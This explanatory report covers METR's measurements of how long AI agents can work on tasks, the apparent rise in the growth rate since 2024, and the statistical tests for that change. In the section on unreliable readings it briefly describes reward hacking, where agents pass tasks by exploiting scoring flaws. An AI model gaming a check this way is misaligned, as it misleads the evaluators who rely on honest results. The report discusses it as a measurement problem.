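# The rise in AI task-length growth from about 3x to about 10x a year, and its causes

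## The two growth rates and the terms needed to compare them

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue. Its time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated chance of success, measured by the working time a skilled human needs for it. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best agents grew a little over 3x a year on average. Fits to models released since 2024 give about 10x a year, and some give more. By February 2026 the comparison had been shortened to about 3x a year before 2024 and about 10x since. But the long-run average already includes models from 2024 and early 2025, so if growth did speed up in 2024, the earlier rate was somewhat lower than that average.

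Both rates are based on measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Its staff left another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to test leading models as an outside party. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies, and that the major AI companies give it computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help with testing.

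### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes about 56 minutes. Speeding up a trading simulation thirtyfold with custom code for graphics chips takes about eight hours.

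METR found those lengths by hiring professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, and timing them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts. At the longer tasks, 286 of the 558 attempts succeeded. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure, with the bar set at human performance where a task had a sliding score. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer. METR describes that decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Rearranged slightly, the formula is:

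p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted for each agent. β sets how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, t / h is 1 and p is one half for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The fit uses the logarithm of t, so going from one minute to two counts the same as going from one hour to two.

In an invented example, three programmers finish a task in 20, 30 and 45 minutes. The geometric mean of their times, the cube root of 20 × 30 × 45, is 30 minutes. Three other tasks have geometric means of 15 minutes, two hours and four hours. An agent attempts each of the four tasks 30 times. It succeeds 24 times on the 15-minute task (80%), 20 times on the 30-minute task (67%), 10 times on the two-hour task (33%) and 6 times on the four-hour task (20%). A curve with h at 60 minutes and β at 1 passes through all four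 success rates. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, even though none of the tasks is one hour long. Its 80% horizon, where the same curve is at 80%, is 15 minutes.

Real data are much less tidy, but the fourfold gap is about right. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two grew at almost the same pace, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

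METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a one-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Combining short tasks does not produce a long one, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. The human times are for a new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project, and someone who already knows it would often be much quicker.

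### From doubling times to annual factors

To get a growth rate, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. If the invented agent above has a successor seven months later with a two-hour horizon, the doubling time between them is seven months. Kwa and colleagues' line gave 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The conversion to growth per year is:

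annual factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3x |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 8x |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10x |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17x |

METR's rounded long-run doubling time is seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before its November 2026 update. Growth of 10x a year requires a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days by fitting models since 2024 on TH1.1, the enlarged task set of January 2026. The same fit on the original set, TH1, gave 109 days.

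That revision shortened the doubling time by only 20 days but raised the annual factor from 10x to 17x. When growth is this fast, a small change in doubling time makes a large difference to the annual factor, so "about 10x" is best read as a round number within a wide range. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave an even wider early range of one to four doublings a year, or 2x to 16x, which includes both 3x and 10x.

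The annual factors also make the change look bigger than it is. Going from 3x to 10x a year roughly doubles the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart, even though the factor more than triples. Equal distances on such a chart stand for equal multiplications, so the slope depends on the number of doublings in a year, which rises from about 1.7 to about 3.3. Because 10 is a little more than 3 × 3, an agent whose horizon grows 10x in a year makes about two years of the earlier progress in one.

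METR has better grounds for confidence in the trend's slope than in its level. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If the test set happens to contain tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon comes out longer, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error in the level, which equals 3.3 doublings, would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only about two years if horizons double every seven months, or by one year if they grow 10x a year.

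### Training, inference and effective compute

A developer can make an agent more capable by training the model differently or by spending more when the model runs.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, including code. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can do it, for instance by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the known one. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to RL for this reason. RL is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

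A program can check the answer to every task in METR's original set. If RL caused the faster growth, its effect should be among the largest on METR's chart, and the growth rate there may be weak evidence about work that programs can't check.

A reasoning model is a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024, according to the journalist Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Reasoning models produce far more text per task than earlier models did, which takes more computing. Running a model after training is called inference, and inference spending is the cost of inference on a given task. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. METR lets its agents work up to a limit on text and time, then checks whether the limit was high enough. A model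 that makes good use of a higher limit can therefore achieve a longer horizon at a higher price.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less computing a developer needs to reach a given capability because methods or data have improved. Multiplying it by the computing used in training gives effective compute. If a developer uses four times as much computing as a year ago, and better methods have halved the amount needed for a given result, effective compute has grown 8x (again, the numbers are invented). The distinction matters because growth in computing is limited by chips and electricity, whereas better methods depend on research.

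METR's tasks cover only part of what models do, so a second measure is useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The commentator Ramez Naam likens it to a general IQ score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that holds, ECI scores rise with the logarithm of task length, and a gain of 15 points in a year would correspond to three doublings, or an 8x increase in task length.

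The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined the AI company's internal data in 2026 and found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before. This figure is a ratio of slopes, so it can't be compared directly with the growth rates of 3x and 10x a year. Going from 3x to 10x a year roughly doubles the slope of the time horizon on a log scale. The two findings are similar in size, although they concern different periods and Anthropic is only one company.

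### The candidate explanations

The apparent speed-up could be a measurement artefact, but only if the measurement error has changed over time. An error that lengthens or shortens all horizons by the same proportion doesn't change the growth rate. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects, among other things, that the tasks are contrived and that the human sample behind the timings is small and biased. These objections concern how long the horizons are, and they affect the growth rate only if the gap between test tasks and ordinary work has widened since 2024. That could have happened if RL improved models mainly on checkable tasks.

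Errors that grow with the horizon threaten the comparison more directly. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only five. The strongest models solve most of the set, so few tasks are left to put an upper bound on their horizons. Lee points to an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact. In March METR (2026) also described a modelling mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. An error like this can make growth look faster than it is, but this one is far too small to account for the acceleration alone, because 20% is little more than a month's growth at 10x a year.

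If the change is real, the main candidate causes are RL on checkable tasks, higher inference spending, faster gains in algorithmic efficiency, and help from AI systems in AI research itself. Faster growth in training compute is another possibility. These causes are hard to separate. RL produces reasoning models, which increase inference spending, and a better RL method is itself a gain in algorithmic efficiency, possibly one that an AI system helped to find.

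The candidate causes differ in how long they can keep raising the growth rate. Suppose the horizon is growing 3.3x a year and a new training method adds a further tripling over one year. Growth that year is about 10x. If the method yields no further improvement, growth returns to 3.3x the next year, but the horizon stays three times longer than it would have been without the method. This is a one-off gain, whereas a lasting driver keeps growth high for years.

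Increased RL spending could produce only a one-off gain, even if the spending continues indefinitely. A developer that raises RL's share of its training budget from 1% to 50% increases RL spending fiftyfold, even if its total budget stays the same, but it can't do that again. After that, RL spending can grow only about as fast as the budget, which is why some forecasters in early 2026 accepted the 10x rate but still expected growth to slow within a year or two. Inference spending is also limited, because nobody will keep paying more for an agent's work than the work is worth. AI help with research is the clearest candidate for a lasting driver, because a better model can speed up work on the next one. But this effect could stall if there aren't enough chips for experiments or if the remaining problems get harder quickly enough.

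A short record does not reliably distinguish a string of one-off gains from a lasting driver. Two years at 10x leave the horizon about nine times longer than two years at 3.3x would have, and either cause could produce that difference. The longer fast growth persists, the less plausible a single push becomes as the explanation. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez relays a similar argument from METR's study of Anthropic, that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the company's speed-up, but none of them explains why it has lasted. Outsiders can check only part of that argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up came from AI.

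## METR's measurements of task length, 2019 to 2026

METR has measured time horizons on three successive task sets: TH1 in March 2025, TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November 2026. The 3x figure comes from fitting the whole series since 2019, including models released after 2024, and the 10x figure comes from fitting only the later models. The choice of tasks also affects the rate, since METR's January 2026 revision raised the later rate without adding any new models.

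### The series of March 2025

TH1 combines three collections of tasks. Kwa and colleagues took 97 from HCAST, whose software tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research problems are rated at eight hours each. The other 66 were new, and are single steps of a software developer's work that last 1 to 30 seconds. METR needed them to measure models from before 2023, which could do very little that took longer.

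The early part of the trend therefore depends on a different kind of task from the later part. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, GPT-3 of 9 seconds and GPT-3.5 of 36 seconds, whereas every leading model since GPT-4 has had a horizon of several minutes or more. Success rates jump at the one-minute boundary between the two kinds of task. To check whether this had distorted the slope, the researchers dropped the short tasks and refitted the trend to models from 2023 to 2025. Growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period. They took this as agreement with the long-run trend, though an early speed-up would also produce this result.

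OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so METR tested the replacements that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted the results at the original models' release dates.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. It randomly draws task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks within them, then individual attempts, and refits the trend, repeating this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the trend depends on which tasks are in the set. It doesn't cover errors in the human times, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for those errors changes the doubling time by less than 10%.

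A later version of the paper, which includes OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, gives a hint of faster growth. o3 was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, or 5.9x a year. Kwa and colleagues wrote only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024", which was reasonable caution because they had just one model above the line and a fit to a single year. By the end of 2025, with more models, the TH1 doubling time since 2024 had fallen to 109 days.

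### How new tasks changed the growth rate

METR enlarged its task set because most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. All the additions were HCAST tasks that had passed METR's quality checks since the first paper. The removed or revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or a way to pass by cheating.

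METR then re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. The doubling time across the whole series stayed at 196 days. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89 because the estimates for earlier models fell and those for later models rose. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for the original March 2023 version fell from 5.4 to 3.5. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320.

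The November 2023 GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 came out two years apart. Between them, the horizon grew 34-fold on TH1, or 5.8x a year, and 89-fold on TH1.1, or 9.4x a year.

Nearly all of the change comes from the tasks, but METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, and the TH1.1 trend uses 11 leading models where the TH1 trend uses 17. The software made little difference. METR ran three models on the new tasks under both systems, and the horizons were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR attributes most of the change in individual models' horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

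METR considers TH1.1 the better set, but says that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It is therefore hard to argue that 89 days is right and 109 days wrong. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 155 were already in TH1 in some form, so a set built from scratch could plausibly have changed the rate more.

| Models in the fit | Task set | Doubling time (95% interval) | Annual factor |
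|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to April 2025 | TH1 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4x |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6x |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6x |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | 10x |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17x |

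METR gave no intervals for the two fits that start in 2024, although the 10x figure depends on fits of this kind. Intervals for the 2024 fits should be wider than those for the fits that start in 2023, because the 2024 fits include fewer models.

Between GPT-2, released in February 2019, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the horizon grew 3.2x a year on TH1 and 2.7x a year on TH1.1. This suggests that growth before 2024 was a little slower than the long-run average, but the estimate is rougher than a fitted trend because it uses only two models, and GPT-2's horizon is rounded to 2 seconds.

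The measured growth rate also depends on the starting date. On TH1.1, the horizon hardly moved for about a year after GPT-4. It was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, 3.6 in November 2023 and about 4 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. GPT-4o, in May, reached only 5 minutes. A line that begins in 2024 leaves out most of this flat stretch, so it is steeper than one that begins in 2023. Part of the fast growth could be recovery from a slow year. Measuring in minutes may also exaggerate the climb, since *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI.

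### The horizons of the main models

The 50% horizons below are METR's, with 95% intervals in brackets. The TH1.1 values up to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR corrected its modelling in March.

| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 sec | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 sec | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 sec | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
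| GPT-4, later version | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min (4.2–18.1) | 5 min (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
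| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | – | about 16 hours |

Neighbouring models often can't be ranked with confidence. For example, the intervals for o3 and GPT-5 overlap on both task sets. But the 61-fold increase on TH1.1 from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) is far larger than any of the intervals. Much of the error is common to all the models, so it cancels when two are compared.

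METR warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon. A fit that starts in 2024 includes so few leading models that leaving out one or two could noticeably change its slope.

### Why readings become unreliable near the top

The hardest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, according to Lee, and Opus 4.6 passed some of them. The upper end of its interval, 66 hours, is 5.5 times the central estimate, while the lower end is less than half the central estimate, so the data constrain the lower end much more tightly than the upper end. At 10x growth a year, the interval covers about 13 months of progress, so one such estimate can't show that the trend has changed.

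Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. As a simplified, invented example, suppose an agent passes 19 of 31 tasks that each take a person eight hours, and its success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, with β at 0.6. The curve through that success rate reaches 50% at about 17 hours. One more pass would raise this horizon to 22 hours, and one fewer would lower it to 14. Shorter tasks also affect a real fit, but a small change in success rate still moves the 50% point a long way when the curve is nearly flat and that point is beyond most of the tasks.

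A related problem is reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. Suppose the agent in the example got three of its 19 passes this way. Its horizon is 17 hours if the passes stand, 13 if METR discards those runs, and 9 if it counts them as failures. The choice would matter less for a model in the middle of the range, because many more ordinary passes and failures would constrain the curve.

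The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks, because most of them are estimates. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If researchers overestimated the human times for only the long tasks, growth would look faster than it was. If those estimates were twice the true times, the measured task lengths for recent models would include one false doubling. Over two years, that could make a true doubling time of 4.2 months look like 3.6 months, or growth of 7x a year look like 10x.

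On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a measured task length of about 16 hours. At the same time, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is therefore very weak evidence of whether growth was speeding up or slowing down in the spring of 2026.

The correction of 3 March 2026 affected the same part of the range. METR had made a mistake in regularisation, a penalty added to a fit to keep its estimates from becoming extreme. Such a penalty can make the fitted curve too flat. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. That would explain why the correction reduced the horizons of recent models the most. METR had listed Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours in February, and by 5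 March Cotra gave a figure of about 12 hours, 17% lower.

Cutting the final horizon by 20% affects the growth rate much less than changing the task set did. Two years at a doubling time of 89 days contain 8.2 doublings, and the cut removes about a third of one. This lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days and lowers annual growth from 17x to 15x.

### The 80% series

One way around the ceiling is to measure the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that talk of Mythos Preview having "broken" the chart was a red herring, because the same tasks leave plenty of room at 80% success. He is right that there is room, since Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour and METR has many tasks of that length, most of them timed with people. But the 80% horizon comes from the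 same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so mistakes in the curve's shape affect it too.

Since 2023 the two series have not always moved together. By one account, the 80% series stalled after GPT-4 and then jumped. The values below combine METR's figures with those collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) when GPT-5 came out. The 80% figure for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The values for Opus 4.6 predate the March correction.

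| Model | Task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | TH1.1 | 3.5 min | 37 sec | 6 |
| GPT-4 (Nov 2023) | TH1.1 | 3.6 min | 34 sec | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Mar 2024) | TH1.1 | 4 min | 29 sec | 8 |
| o3 (Apr 2025) | TH1 | 92 min | 20 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | TH1 | 137 min | 25 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | TH1 | 289 min | 27 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | TH1.1 | 14.5 hours | 63 min | 14 |

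Between 2023 and early 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons both stalled and then rose steeply. For a year after GPT-4, the 80% horizon stayed at about half a minute and the 50% horizon at about four minutes. On TH1, the 80% horizon then went from about one minute for the November 2023 GPT-4 to 20 minutes for o3, while the 50% horizon went from 8.5 minutes to just over an hour and a half. The 80% horizon may have risen faster over this period, but the rounding of "one minute" makes the comparison rough.

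Later, between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only about a third, so the ratio between them grew from about 5 to about 11. Under METR's formula, this ratio is 4^(1/β), where β is the steepness of the fitted curve, because the odds of success at 80% are four to one. β therefore fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. The curve became flatter because Opus 4.5 improved on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on shorter ones.

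Noise could account for some of this. If Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon on TH1 was 135 minutes, which is inside its interval, the ratio would be 5 again. That is less likely given its interval on TH1.1, which starts at 170 minutes. Opus 4.6 then more than doubled the 80% horizon, but that comparison mixes the two task sets, so some of the increase may come from the change of tasks.

Using only TH1.1 figures avoids the mixing. From the November 2023 GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, a little over two years, the 80% horizon grew from 34 seconds to 63 minutes, or about 8x a year. The 50% horizon grew about 11x a year using the February figures, or 10x using the corrected 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Each rate compares two models rather than fitting a trend to many, and the comparison starts in the flat stretch after GPT-4. Still, 8x is more than double the 3.5x a year that Kwa and colleagues found for the 80% horizon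 over 2019 to 2025. The speed-up therefore doesn't depend only on the few very long tasks in the set, although they may have made it look somewhat larger.

### The November 2026 task set

Longer tasks would address the ceiling more directly, but they are expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If only half the attempts succeeded, as on TH1's longer tasks, one usable timing would cost about $16,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on work lasting several weeks, since a lot of them would have to quit their jobs.

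METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original set. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at work that requires judgment.

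Across the TH1.1 and TH2 tasks, the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days), equivalent to growth of about 10x a year. This is longer than the January 2026 estimate of 89 days and almost the same as the 109 days on TH1. The increase from 89 days is not good evidence that growth slowed during 2026, because replacing part of the task set had already moved the estimate by 20 days. The three estimates put growth since 2024 at roughly 10x to 17x a year, well above the long-run 3x to 4x.

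## Statistical tests for a change of rate around 2024

Fits that start in 2024 give faster growth than fits that start in 2019, but analysts chose 2024 after looking at the chart. Almost any noisy series contains a steep stretch that someone can pick out afterwards. A fair test for a change of rate has to use the whole record and allow for the date having been chosen after seeing the data.

### One line against two

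A lasting change of rate would put a bend in the straight line that METR fits to the logarithm of the horizon. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since the two halves can have the same slope. The question is whether it fits better by more than its extra flexibility would achieve on noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) puts a price on that flexibility:

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln(n)

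A lower score is better. Here n is the number of AI models, RSS is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line, and k is the number of fitted values. A straight line has two, a height and a slope, and a bent line has four because it adds a second slope and the date of the bend.

Twelve of the 17 leading models on TH1 are enough to show the calculation. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's TH1 data, lists time horizons of 2.4 seconds (unrounded) for GPT-2, 18.7 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 22 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024). A straight line through the 12 models has a doubling time of 198 days, close to METR's 196, and an RSS of 5.0, with distances measured in doublings. The best bent line has a doubling time of 225 days until June 2024 and 123 days after that, with an RSS of 1.7. The closer fit lowers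 BIC by 12.6 and the two extra parameters raise it by 5.0, so the bent line is better by 7.6.

That difference corresponds to odds of about 45 to 1 in favor of a bend, if a bend and a straight line were considered equally likely beforehand. If the straight line was considered four times as likely, the odds fall to about 11 to 1. Both figures overstate the evidence for a bend, because BIC treats the errors as independent and METR's models all took the same tests. If the tasks of an hour or two happen to be easy for AI, the estimates for all recent models will be too high, which looks like a bend.

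Another test is to fit a straight line to the earlier models and check how well it predicts the later ones. A line through the eight models up to September 2024 predicts 33 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but METR measured 56, or 1.7 times as long. For Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the line predicts 78 minutes, but METR measured 289, or 3.7 times as long. A single jump in level would have kept this ratio constant, so its increase favours a change of slope.

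### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this kind of prediction test to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch AI built the two indices with item-response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and predicts success from the gap between them. It also estimates how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. The method puts models on a common scale even when they were tested on benchmarks of different difficulty.

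The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint, chosen by BIC | Changes at most once |
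| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

On the METR series, y is already a logarithm, so even the straight line stands for exponential growth in the horizon.

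Each test began with a small training set, which for METR's series ended in January 2024. The researchers fitted all eight curves to it, predicted the later results, then added one observation and repeated the process. This method, called expanding-window validation, resembles real forecasting because the curves are fitted only to data from before the results they predict. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a period the researchers chose in advance.

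The full analysis was repeated on four versions of the data. One kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series of the best score, one staying level between records and the other rising smoothly from one record to the next. Smoothing prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

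On three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index), Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up, compared with a single line starting in 2023. The best curve across the three separated reasoning models from other models, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. For a horizon growing 3x a year, doubling the slope gives 9x a year and tripling it gives 27x, so the 10x figure is near the lower end.

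The reasoning split has an advantage over the other seven curves because it uses each model's type as well as its date. But Epoch AI included it when the speed-up was already visible, and holding back data doesn't correct for hindsight in the choice of curves. The result also doesn't isolate a cause because, as Epoch AI points out, models began to write out their reasoning in the same few months that developers increased RL and inference spending.

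A test can also favour faster growth since 2024 without settling whether the rate is now constant or still rising. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the split on individual measures, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian item-response model of the TH1.1 data, in which four growth curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

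WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on this kind of work, in which models have no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. But the WeirdML data begin only about a year before reasoning models. When models arrive at a steady pace, the uncertainty in a slope is proportional to the length of the record to the power of −1.5, so the slope is 2.8 times as uncertain with one year of data as with two. The test could therefore easily miss a doubling of the slope. The WeirdML result is a reason to doubt that the speed-up is general, but it is only weak evidence that progress on this benchmark did not speed up.

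### The date of the break and the reasoning-model explanation

If reasoning models caused the change, the break should come no earlier than September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. A separate piecewise fit to METR's leading models puts the break several months before that. The analyst repeated the fit several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024. Half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May, and only 5% came after about 11 May.

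Some models without long written reasoning were apparently already on the faster trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, yet its TH1 horizon was twice that of GPT-4o, released five weeks before, and close to that of o1-preview, released three months later.

One reply is that developers were using RL in training before reasoning models appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering for its time, which led some observers to suspect that Anthropic had already used RL on coding tasks. If they are right, RL would explain an early break, but a breakpoint alone can't confirm that explanation.

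The method also makes the estimated date earlier. A bent line has to be continuous, but Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a jump in level as well as a steeper slope. Suppose that in mid-September 2024 horizons rose 1.5x overnight and growth went from 3.3x to 10x a year. The new line, extended backwards, would meet the old one in early May, more than four months earlier. A fit that makes the two lines meet would put the break in spring 2024, even though nothing changed until September. This resolves most of the conflict over dates, but it doesn't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result.

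The data don't fix the date tightly either. On the 12 TH1 models above, moving the bend from June 2024 to April or October worsens BIC by less than 1. In a separate analysis of data up to late 2025, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 on METR's series. It put the speed-up at 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's series. A slope 40% steeper turns growth of 3x a year into 4.7x, so the size of the change was also in dispute at that point.

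The analyst who found the April breakpoint at first thought that reasoning was an imperfect match for it. After fitting separate lines to models with and without written reasoning, this time including models that had set no record, the analyst concluded that reasoning was probably responsible. But RL grew at about the same time, so this fit, like Epoch AI's, cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of RL.

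### How much depends on the starting model

A growth rate calculated from only two models depends strongly on which model it starts from. The table gives months per doubling, calculated from METR's values and the models' release dates. TH1.1 has no value for GPT-2, so both columns use its TH1 value.

| Comparison | Months apart | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 49 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
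| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 | 29 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 | 17 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

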